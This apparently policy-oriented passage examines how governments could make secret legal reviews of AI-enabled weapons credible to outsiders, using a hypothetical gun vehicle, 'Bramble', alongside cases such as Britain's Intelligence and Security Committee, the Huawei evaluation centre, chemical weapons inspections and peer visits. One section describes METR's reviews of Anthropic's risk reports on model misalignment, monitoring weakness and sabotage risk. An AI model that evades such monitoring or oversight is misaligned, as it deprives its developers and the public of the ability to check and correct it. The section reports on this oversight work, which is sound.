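Austria told the same meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a position similar to Austria's, finding that the report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

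Some states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference of the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to do so. On 20 November the conference decided that the experts would continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

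The delay matters much more for the duty to review than for the exchange of practice. A protocol that clearly required reviews could have bound any state that joined it, including states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, Israel and Türkiye. Those states can now continue to treat reviews as a matter of national policy, or of whatever other obligations they accept. The delay has less effect on the exchange of practice because a treaty that merely encouraged states to share their procedures would leave them as free to refuse as they are today. The longer mandate also gives delegations time to improve or weaken the clause.

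Two other diplomatic efforts have produced similar promises. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it undertake to release "appropriate" information about the measures they take, including legal reviews, but each state decides what is appropriate. The REAIM summits on military AI began in The Hague the same year. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present, not including the United States or China, backed a text that included sharing information on national oversight where national security allows.

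### Is an exchange of practice worth having?

Sceptics object that exchanging practice lends a government legitimacy without providing evidence. An official can present a well-designed procedure to foreign colleagues and then truthfully tell parliament that the ministry takes part in international exchanges on legal reviews, but parliament would learn nothing new about Bramble. If the exchange is private, parliament may not even see the procedure. The objection is strongest where a careless ministry can benefit from the reputation of careful ones by taking part alongside them.

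Supporters reply that the states that matter will accept nothing stronger. They can point out that rival states agreed to the Geneva text, whereas the Australian expert meetings on legal reviews drew mainly on like-minded states. An American lawyer could now cite a consensus report when asking a Russian or Chinese counterpart how their reviews work. The counterpart could decline to answer, but would find it harder to call the question improper. Exchanges can also improve the reviews, which benefits civilians even if outsiders find the reviews no more believable.

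The September debate supports the claim that binding or intrusive measures would fail. The United States opposed the word "must", Russia rejected a duty to maintain internal investigations, and Türkiye ruled out any obligation to share source code, which no one had yet proposed. Because the states decide by consensus, any one of these objections could have blocked the whole report.

The case against small additions is weaker. In the statements described above, governments argued about verbs and about which modifications count. None proposed that states publish how many weapons they had reviewed in a year, or how many of those reviews had led to changes, so none had to explain why these figures must stay secret. An enemy could do little with them, especially if a state combined several years or many kinds of weapon. The experts have until 2028 to try wording of this kind. A government that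 wants its reviews believed could also publish the figures without waiting for the Geneva talks, and its allies would then have to explain why they could not do the same.

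## Cleared reviewers who see the secret file and publish a conclusion

Outsiders would still learn little about the quality of any one review from counts of reviews and refusals. A government that won't publish the secret file can show it to a cleared reviewer, a person or body outside the reviewing authority. The reviewer questions the people who did the work and publishes a conclusion without the secrets. For Bramble, the hypothetical gun vehicle, the conclusion might be that the trials were large enough to support every permission the military lawyer gave. Parliament would then know something about the evidence that it couldn't learn from any published procedure, without the government giving an enemy any hint about rain or darkness.

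Outsiders need reasons to think that the cleared reviewer is independent of the ministry, understands the trials and is free to publish bad news. The last is the easiest to check, because a body that has publicly criticised the ministry has shown that it doesn't approve everything. The arrangement works best for convincing a state's own parliament, courts or public. A rival state has little reason to believe a reviewer appointed by its opponent, and would prefer to send its own reviewer.

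### A parliamentary committee with access to secrets

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the intelligence staff of three government departments. Its nine members, from both Houses of Parliament, are subject to the Official Secrets Act and routinely see highly classified material. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee sets its own agenda and questions ministers, agency heads and senior officials. It held 35 full meetings in the two years to March 2025.

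Before anyone else reads a report, the agencies check its facts and then ask for redactions, and the committee makes them show how publication would do damage. If the committee refuses a cut that an agency thinks essential, the head of the agency must appear in person to argue for it. The report then goes to the prime minister. The committee may not lay it before Parliament until the prime minister has confirmed that it contains nothing harmful to the agencies' work, or has consulted the committee and the committee has removed the harmful material. Three asterisks mark every cut.

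This procedure puts the burden of proof on the agencies, which is better than a classification that nobody has to defend. But the prime minister, who is responsible for the agencies, still makes the final decision. Readers can also tell from the asterisks only that something is missing, not whether a conclusion depended on it.

The committee does criticise the government. In July 2023 it reported that the resources devoted to the threat from China were "completely inadequate", and that until recently the agencies had not recognised that they had any responsibility for countering Chinese interference in Britain. The government's reply repeatedly implied that these findings were out of date. The committee's chairman answered that the government's China policy had moved at a "glacial pace", so keeping up with it had not been hard.

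A government can also weaken a report by delaying it. The government held up the committee's inquiry into intelligence partnerships with other countries after the committee had finished taking evidence, and the report took over two years to publish. Such a delay would matter even more for a weapon like Bramble, because the army might have replaced the software several times before anyone read the review's conclusion.

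The committee's most serious complaint is that its own staff and budget come under the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees. In May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) called this an "oversight crisis", and in July it repeated that an overseer should not be "beholden to" an organisation it oversees (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). By December it was reporting that problems with staffing, governance and its remit had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It had nine full-time staff and a budget of £1.4 million after a staff cut of more than 40 per cent, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine. In February 2026 Lewis (2026), a former chairman, was still complaining to the House of Commons about the Cabinet Office's "dominant role" (*Cabinet Office*).

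An executive can therefore capture an overseer without censoring it, by deciding how many staff the overseer has. The committee also ceases to exist whenever Parliament dissolves. When Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, Britain had no such committee from 30 May to 16 December. Outsiders know about these weaknesses because the committee can publish complaints about its treatment. Any body that reads weapons reviews should have the same right.

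The committee could not currently review Bramble, because its remit in the Ministry of Defence covers intelligence and the lawyers who review British weapons work in a defence think tank.

### A one-off review of surveillance powers

A government can instead appoint cleared reviewers to answer a single question. In 2016, while Parliament was debating what became the Investigatory Powers Act, the British government asked David Anderson, a barrister and the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the intelligence agencies' "bulk" powers. These powers let the agencies collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom they do not suspect of anything. Anderson's team included a technical expert who had worked at GCHQ, a former senior police investigator, and a barrister with experience of secret evidence.

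The four reviewers had clearance to see the agencies' secret records. They questioned intelligence staff and examined about sixty case studies. Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) described these cases in a form that could be published and gave a separate verdict on each power. It found the operational case proven for three powers and "not yet proven" for the fourth, hacking into equipment in bulk. The criticism was mild, but the government had wanted all four powers, and Parliament could see from the verdicts which one had the weakest evidence.

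Separate verdicts on the legal reasoning and the evidence would suit a weapons review too. A cleared reviewer could report that Bramble's legal reasoning is sound but the evidence for one of its permissions is thin, without naming the permission.

The team's backgrounds made it competent, but sceptics could object that several members had spent years working for the state. The government also asked the team only whether the powers were useful, and left Parliament to decide whether they were proportionate or desirable. A defence minister could likewise ask only whether Bramble's trials were competent, so that nobody outside the ministry examined the legal standard. Cleared reviewers should therefore publish the question they were asked along with their answer.

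Having no permanent post to protect helps a temporary reviewer stay independent. But Anderson's team could not stay to see how the agencies used the powers, and a temporary reviewer of Bramble would have left before version 3 of the software arrived. Anderson's one recommendation was a standing panel of technical advisers, and Parliament wrote it into the Act.

### Grading secret technical work

An experienced lawyer can compare a case study with the records behind it, but checking software takes staff with different skills. Britain assembled such a staff to examine equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and gave it source code. Its staff needed the same level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. By the end of 2018 the centre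 had 38 staff, and it completed evaluations of 39 products that year.

This arrangement looked like capture from the start. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee said it had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre and was concerned to learn that Huawei did. It called the arrangement "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). But GCHQ saw advantages in leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll. After a review, the Government decided to strengthen oversight of the centre and give GCHQ a leading role in its senior appointments.

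An oversight board followed in 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the evaluation centre every year to check that it could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

Each year the board published a conclusion based on secret technical work. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". It offered "only limited assurance" in its *2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18. Its assurance was still limited in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), because of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The evaluators had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies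 in 2018.

A grade is more convincing if it has gone down at some point than if it has never changed. The board also recorded that the National Cyber Security Centre did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. A reviewer who rejects the most serious charge but upholds a lesser one is probably not just following a political line.

The 2019 report had no confidential annex, and every board member, including Huawei's, agreed to it. It described types of flaw, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that the public could reach, but not how to exploit any particular one. A report on Bramble could similarly name the type of failure, such as poor recognition of surrender, and withhold the distance or lighting at which it happened. This works less well if the type alone would help an enemy. For example, a report that the weapon fails in heavy rain would tell an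 enemy when to attack.

The board also acknowledged a gap in its evidence. Engineers convert source code into a binary, the form a machine can run, and the evaluators could not confirm that the binaries in British networks had been built from the code they had read. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to repeat reliably. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted that by the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose binaries could be matched to their source code. A cleared reviewer would need to check for the same match in Bramble's software.

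The audits of independence also had limits. Ernst & Young checked budgets, recruitment and the supply of equipment, among other things, but did not judge the evaluators' technical skill or whether the whole model of governance was appropriate. The audit for 2020 found that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late, though the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's work. An unspecified contractual matter was more worrying because, in practice, it limited the National Cyber Security Centre's freedom to choose the products for evaluation. A defence ministry could restrict a cleared reviewer in the same way, by sending files slowly or offering only favourable ones.

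In 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new American sanctions would prevent it from giving enough assurance about them. An equivalent rule for weapons would bar the army from fielding anything the cleared reviewer cannot check, which few ministries would accept in wartime.

Huawei was an easier subject than a defence ministry would be. It was a foreign supplier, and the official who chaired the board worked for a state that had reasons to distrust the company. A ministry that wants Bramble would be buying the weapon, reviewing its legality and holding the secret information about it. A board for weapons reviews would need a chair who answers to parliament, because a chair from the ministry would be reviewing a colleague's work.

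### Saying how the hidden evidence changed the verdict

A published conclusion is more useful if the reviewer explains how much it rests on material that readers cannot see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2026 when it reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. They wrote that these examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk was low, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (AI behaviour that its developers did not intend).

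The statement about the withheld examples reveals none of them, but it gives readers a reason to be less confident. A cleared reviewer of Bramble could write that the secret trial results made the approval look weaker, or stronger, than the public summary did. An enemy could not use that statement to plan an attack, and a ministry would find it harder to publish a flattering summary.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. In response to the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but did not change its conclusions. The veto still matters because the public might never have heard of a review the company blocked. That month Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese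 news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but the greater access brought more redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

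METR also kept its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The November terms are better for a weapons review than the October ones. Readers see less of the evidence, but the reviewer sees much more and can tell readers where evidence is missing. The asterisks that mark redactions in the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports would be more informative if the committee added a note, as METR did, on whether a finding depended on the hidden passage.

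Another easy safeguard is to give reviewers drafts both with and without redactions, as Anthropic did with its own report for METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has both versions can check whether the public one misleads. In Bramble's case, a summary that mentioned the near-perfect daylight score but left out the rain would mislead even though every line was accurate, and only someone with the full file would notice.

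### What the US Congress learns about autonomous weapons

The United States already requires some reporting on weapons like Bramble. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Defense Department to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. An earlier act requires the department to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, the policy under which senior officials review such weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of waivers. The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

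Notice of waivers is a useful addition because officials are most tempted to skip steps in urgent cases. But the reports concern the policy approval, so a member of Congress could learn that senior officials had approved Bramble but not what the lawyers concluded or how the software performed in the rain. The reports go to congressional committees, so the public has to rely on what members are willing and allowed to repeat.

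If officials decided that the directive's approval rules did not cover Bramble, there would be no approval or waiver to report. The committees could guard against this by asking for a list of the borderline systems that officials had decided were exempt, with the reason for each.

Congress has a better source of technical evidence in the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office it created in 1983. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported whether the trials were adequate and whether the weapon worked. The office publishes an annual report, in which it has criticised its own department. For years it listed faults in the F-35 fighter while the department kept buying the aircraft.

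The Pentagon's weapons-testing office does not decide whether a weapon is lawful, but it does judge the weapon's trials, and outsiders lack that judgement when a legal review is secret. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Some of its work may have been duplicated, but the other testers belong to the services that want the weapons. Halving the staff also makes it harder to find people who can examine machine-learned software as well as aircraft and ships.

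### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a faster way to inform legislators. Their scheme covers offensive cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive tools. After authorising the deployment of such a weapon, the government would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets.

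The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for deploying and commanding the system, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would publish a redacted finding, while the underlying evidence would stay secret.

A ministry could satisfy that duty with a page of reassurances, so Malik and colleagues add a second step, a closed session in which the committee could question the technical staff who did the review. A false written statement is easy to produce, but several people will struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. In Bramble's case, a committee could ask who ordered the surrender trials and how version 1 had scored. An official who had signed the approval without reading the file would soon struggle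 to answer.

Legislators may not want to do this work. Political scientists distinguish "police-patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which they wait for complaints. They expect legislators to prefer the second because it takes less effort. Malik and colleagues reply that a dated notice both alerts legislators and gives them a definite place to start looking. This is plausible, though they know of no direct test of this in secret oversight.

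The 72 hours also run from the authorisation, so a weapon could be in use before the committee heard of it. The notice therefore helps more with later accountability than with prevention. This delay is unnecessary for an ordinary weapon, because years may pass between the first legal advice and the first use.

Malik and colleagues then asked whether six existing bodies could receive such a notice. They read the laws governing each body and scored it on access, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish and remit over AI or cyber operations.

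| Body | Access to secrets | Published findings | Obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | By law | Yes, after the prime minister's review | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of a current operation |
| US: House and Senate intelligence committees | By law | Limited | They receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
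| Australia: joint committee on intelligence and security | By law | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France: parliamentary delegation on intelligence | By law | Limited | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany: parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but may refuse | Limited | Its remit leaves out the armed forces' cyber units |
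| India: standing committee on defence | Voluntary only | No | It has no right to secret briefings |

Five of the six bodies have some legal access to secret material and can meet in private. At most one, the pair of American committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today, and only for covert action by the intelligence services. Malik and colleagues found that the laws that give these bodies access often exclude particular operations. They think this was a political bargain in which governments opened their files on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess an operation in progress.

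Even when the Pentagon must tell Congress about an operation, the American rules are uneven. It has 48 hours to notify Congress in writing of a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person. But it reports offensive cyber operations in a single quarterly briefing, so the authorisation of one autonomous tool could easily go unnoticed.

The bar on examining current operations is a smaller obstacle for weapons reviews than for cyber operations. A legal review of Bramble is a decision about equipment, made before any operation begins, so a committee could be told about it without second-guessing a commander in the field. The bar matters more once Bramble is in service. A committee that wanted to know whether soldiers were keeping the gun locked at night would have to examine operations, and Australian law would exclude even those that had ended. For the review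 itself, the bigger problem is that most of the bodies in the table oversee intelligence agencies, while a defence ministry is responsible for weapons reviews.

Canada has a more sensible rule. Its committee of parliamentarians may review any national-security activity unless the activity is ongoing and a minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee may review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would combine this rule with the duty to notify that they propose. The committee would hold the record from the beginning, and the minister could postpone its examination but not prevent it.

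A government can also avoid scrutiny by making sure the duty to give notice never arises. In the original scheme, that duty depends on the government's own finding about who commanded the weapon, so a government that never made the finding would owe no notice. Malik and colleagues call this the real vulnerability of their scheme and propose attaching the duty to the authorisation instead. That would close this gap, but officials would still decide what counts as an autonomous weapon.

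For weapons reviews, the notice could instead depend on an event that is hard to avoid, such as signing a contract or issuing the equipment to troops. The committee would then receive a notice for all AI software that helps find, select or attack targets, including software that lawyers had decided did not need a review. Britain already records such decisions. A cleared reviewer who could read the reasons would soon see whether lawyers were calling software "not a weapon" to avoid reviewing it.

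### The double black box

Reviewers who have access to the file may still not understand the system it describes. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, makes this argument in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Secrecy is the outer box, since the public and most legislators cannot see what security agencies do. The AI system is the inner box, because even the officials who use it may not know how it reaches its results. Deeks argues that the combination weakens the usual checks on secret power, because legislators, courts and inspectors can't ask good questions about a decision that the agency itself cannot fully explain.

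A cleared reviewer gets past the secrecy but still can't see how the AI model reaches its results. The evaluators of Huawei's equipment could at least read the code line by line, and GCHQ still warned that nobody could go through more than a million lines and be sure of finding everything. A reviewer would learn very little from reading the numbers that make up Bramble's model.

The inner box is less of an obstacle if the reviewer can run tests, because a tester can count how often Bramble fails to recognise a surrender without knowing how it recognises one. If the cleared reviewer stages 300 surrenders that the developer has never seen, and Bramble recognises them all, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such scenes is below about 1 per cent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The result covers only the kinds of surrender that somebody thought to stage. Even so, it is better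 evidence than the ministry's own trials, because the developer could not have prepared the software for these scenes.

That takes people and equipment that most overseers lack. The Huawei centre completed roughly one product evaluation a year for each member of staff. If a state fielded ten AI-enabled weapons and updated each three times in the first year, cleared reviewers would have 40 versions to evaluate. At the Huawei centre's pace, that would take about 40 people, nearly as many as Hegseth left to oversee operational testing for the whole American military.

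A smaller team of reviewers could choose a few versions at random and test those thoroughly. The ministry would not know in advance which ones, so it would have a reason to prepare every file properly. The reviewers would have to control the choice, without the kind of contractual limit that troubled the Huawei board. They would also need the right to publish a complaint if the ministry refused to hand over a file.

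## Letting other states look without taking secrets away

A foreign government that distrusts another state's cleared reviewers may want to send its own people. Arms control, product certification and civil aviation all have schemes in which one state lets others inspect while keeping some things hidden.

In some of these schemes, visitors inspect an object or a place, such as a new tank or a factory, and judge it for themselves. In others, they judge whether a national authority is competent to do the checking on everyone's behalf. For weapons reviews, this difference matters more than how much access the host gives. To check Bramble, the hypothetical gun vehicle, visitors would need the secrets in its file, and they would learn little about the next weapon. If they checked Bramble's reviewers instead, they could learn something about every review those reviewers do, without seeing Bramble.

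### Managed access to a suspected site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection". The inspectors come from the treaty's own organisation and cannot be from either state, though the accuser may send an observer. Because the site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the rules in the Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* provide for "managed access", in which the host may shield those secrets but must satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

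The host may learn which site the inspectors want to see only 12 hours before they land. The two sides can argue for days about the site's boundary, but while they do, somebody must log every vehicle that leaves, which makes it harder to truck evidence away. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Before the inspectors go in, the host tells them what it considers sensitive. It may remove papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into part of the site. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings. The inspectors choose which ones, so the host can't steer them towards buildings with nothing to hide, but they can still miss something. If one of 30 buildings hides a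 production line and they may enter ten, they have one chance in three of finding it.

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the inspectors' concern in other ways. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let them look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but it may not use them to hide a breach of the treaty.

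The inspectors have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. Their preliminary report goes to the accuser, the host and the treaty's Executive Council. The host can ask for confidential material to be cut from the final version, but the organisation's secretariat decides whether to cut it. Detailed information about the suspected breach stays with the secretariat. The report must also assess how much access the host gave and whether that was enough for the inspection, so a host can't get a clean report by refusing access.

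These are good rules, but nobody knows how they would work against a host with something to hide. By 2020, 23 years after the treaty came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered a request after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, and described it as "uncharted territory". A request amounts to an accusation, which may explain the reluctance. Visits to a reviewing authority would have a better chance if they were routine.

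Managed access could protect some of Bramble's secrets. The army could shroud the antennas and still let visitors compare the software version in the vehicle with the version on the approval. Managed access would work much less well for the trial results. A state hosting chemical weapons inspectors may cover things "not related to chemical weapons", so it can hide a secret radar without hiding the answer to the inspectors' question. But Bramble's error rate in heavy rain is the very thing the army wants to hide and the visitors want to know. Without a measuring device that hides its own data, the army could offer only a substitute, such as the number of trial runs without the results.

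### A demonstration on the host's terms

The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules agreed by the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is less demanding. The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in Europe or Central Asia, the area the document covers, commits to demonstrating the weapon to the other states within a year. The host supplies basic technical data and photographs, and decides how long the demonstration lasts and what it includes.

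Visitors can confirm that a new tank exists, and may see it drive or fire if the host wishes. They then report to their own governments and don't have to reach a joint finding. Nobody has to tell them whether a lawyer reviewed the tank. The host can hide almost everything inside the tank, which is probably why rival alliances could agree to the scheme.

It would do little for AI-enabled weapons. Putting new software in an old vehicle doesn't make it a new type, and a light gun vehicle such as Bramble might not fit any of the listed categories. Even a generous demonstration would be poor evidence about software. The host would choose the scenes, and even if Bramble wrongly fired on one surrendering soldier in five, it would get through five staged surrenders without a mistake about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

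The Vienna Document remains formally in force, but it isn't working as intended. Its promise of openness is politically binding, and it lasted about as long as both sides wanted it to. The OSCE last reissued the document in 2011, and Russia resisted later attempts to modernise it. In February 2022 Ukraine used its provisions to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near the border, and Russia did not answer. After the invasion that month, Russia largely stopped taking part.

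### Visits by invitation

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to file a declaration every year, but *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that only 54 per cent did so in 2023 and that the treaty's small support unit has no mandate to assess the declarations. In a paper for the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011), France suggested peer review instead. It took the idea from the international task force on money laundering, whose members assess how well the others apply its recommendations.

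France tried this approach in December 2013. Experts from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, heard French officials explain how they license work on dangerous pathogens, control exports and train scientists. The experts then visited two laboratories to see the rules in practice and filled in a questionnaire. France chose the subjects, took the lead in choosing the guests, and wrote the paper reporting on the visit to other members. The guests found the laboratory visits most useful, but some still said they would prefer a formal verification regime.

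Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands added a useful step in 2015. Their experts first assessed parts of one another's declarations on paper, then visited the facilities to check the declarations against what was there. The written assessments were not openly available, so other states could not see which doubts the visits had settled.

Germany went further in 2016 by opening its military laboratory in Munich, which works on defence against biological weapons, to visiting experts. *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) gives an independent observer's account of the visit. Twelve experts toured about 60 rooms. They could question staff, glance through laboratory notebooks and read papers classified up to "restricted", but had to leave their phones and other devices outside the labs. The hosts covered the nameplates on the doors, and promised to explain any refusal and offer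 an alternative. Several rooms stayed sealed, and the hosts said this was because workers were removing asbestos. That was very likely true, but a host with something to hide could give the same reason.

The visitors had an hour to agree on an assessment. They found everything they saw consistent with defensive work, but one team leader declined to write "full compliance" because they hadn't seen everything. Guests let things go that an inspector would pursue. The visitors had asked for a safety incident report and never received it, but they assumed this was an oversight, and their summary noted only that the report could have been made available. They also thought it was not ideal that one senior member of staff managed projects while leading on both safety and security, but that criticism does not appear in Lentzos's account of the summary they presented to their hosts.

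Georgia's 2018 exercise shows how little such a visit can do to persuade a determined opponent. Russia had accused a public health laboratory in Tbilisi of working on biological weapons. Georgia opened it to 19 experts from 17 countries, chosen by the organisers after an open call, and four of them entered the high-security laboratory. The visitors' summary was to be open to every BWC member, according to a paper for the BWC Meeting of the States Parties (2018). They reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia was not among the 17 countries, and in a diplomatic note the month before, it had complained that such peer review created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency".

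Iran also warned of a "false sense of assurance", and another government told Johns Hopkins University researchers that the assurance was largely illusory because the host controls all access. Both critics are right that six friendly visits in nine years prove little about whether anyone is hiding a weapons programme.

But the visits did find faults that the hosts could correct. In 2017 experts from ten countries, including China, told Morocco that it needed a list of dangerous materials and a body to coordinate its ministries. Morocco published the recommendations and held a seminar a year later to plan the changes. Espona adds that it is often unclear whether hosts fill the gaps that visitors find. Members may yet agree on something stronger, since a 2022 conference gave them a chance to revive what Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) call "long-stalled discussions" on verification in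 *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*.

### Auditing the people who certify

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what the product should protect against, and a licensed laboratory tests those claims. The laboratory's detailed report could help an attacker, so it goes to a national certifier and stays confidential. If the certifier is satisfied, it publishes a certificate and a short report that gives the version tested, the claims, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product.

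A weapons review works much like product certification. An official who did not run the tests reads confidential results and approves a particular version for particular uses. The certifier, however, publishes a report on every product it approves.

States that join the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates without reading the laboratories' reports. They can do this because experienced certifiers audit each newcomer before its certificates count. The arrangement's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) describes the procedure. The arrangement had 35 participants after Bangladesh joined, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, though some accept certificates without issuing any.

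The audit team has at least two experts, each with two years' experience as a certifier. About four weeks before the visit, they start reading the newcomer's rules, including those on staff training and conflicts of interest. The newcomer offers at least two real evaluations and the team picks one. The auditors then spend up to two weeks on site. They sign non-disclosure agreements, interview the certifiers and read every document the certifiers used, from the laboratory's technical reports to the minutes of meetings.

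The auditors check whether the certifier had good enough evidence to judge the laboratory's work, and whether it noticed problems and made sure the laboratory resolved them, but they don't repeat the work themselves. If the newcomer can't share one of its internal documents, it must supply the necessary information in another form, such as a redacted copy. The auditors' findings go to a committee of the member states, and the newcomer has six months to deal with them before the members vote. The newcomer pays the auditors' costs whether or not it passes.

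The weakest point is the choice of evaluations. Almost any certifier could find two good files, so the team should pick from a complete list.

The scheme has lasted, but a competent certifier can still miss a serious fault. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used family of certified chips generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Members also recognise one another's certificates only up to the second of seven levels of assurance, unless the product follows a jointly agreed set of requirements. A two-week visit won't persuade states this careful about firewalls to accept one another's legal approvals of weapons.

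The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also checks national authorities and does not certify aircraft. Its auditors examine whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. ICAO publishes the scores, along with a warning if a country fails to resolve a serious safety concern in time. Thailand received such a warning in June 2015 and had to re-examine its airlines before ICAO lifted it in October 2017. While the warning was in place, some countries restricted new flights by Thai carriers. A ministry whose weapons reviewers did badly during a visit would face no comparable penalty unless its allies or customers imposed one.

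### A peer visit to a reviewing authority

States could combine the best parts of these schemes in a visit to the lawyers who review weapons. At the expert meetings that Australia has convened, officials describe their own procedures to foreign colleagues, but nobody checks the descriptions. A visit could do so in about two weeks, with a team of three or four experienced weapons reviewers and an engineer who understands tests of machine-learned software:

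1. A month beforehand, the host sends its rules, an organisation chart, the reviewers' qualifications and a blank review form. The visitors meet on their own to divide up the work, which the group in Munich did not do.
2. The visitors interview the reviewers one at a time, without their superiors. They put the same questions to test engineers and procurement managers, such as when a lawyer last held up a project and what happened next.
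3. They hand over an invented case that the host has not seen, and watch the reviewers work on it for several days.
4. They pick two closed reviews from a numbered list, perhaps of weapons that have left service. The host may cover the weapon's name, performance and conditions of use. It should leave the dates, the signatures and any requests for more tests, or explain why it can't and offer something else.
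5. The visitors write their report without the host in the room. The host may remove secrets but not criticism, and the published version mentions any access it refused. Six months later the host publishes what it has changed.

A file like Bramble's would suit the third step because nothing in it is secret. The visitors could plant faults in it and see which ones the reviewers noticed. They would have to change the details for each visit, since a host could memorize a case it had seen before.

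| Planted in the file | What a careful reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| Hardly any training images of soldiers surrendering | Order surrender trials |
| 60 night runs without a mistake, presented as proof of safety | Keep the gun locked at night and ask for more runs |
| A software update described only as saving battery power | Ask whether the developer retrained the model |
| A map that shows a village 400 metres from the base | Set a minimum distance, or exclude that base |
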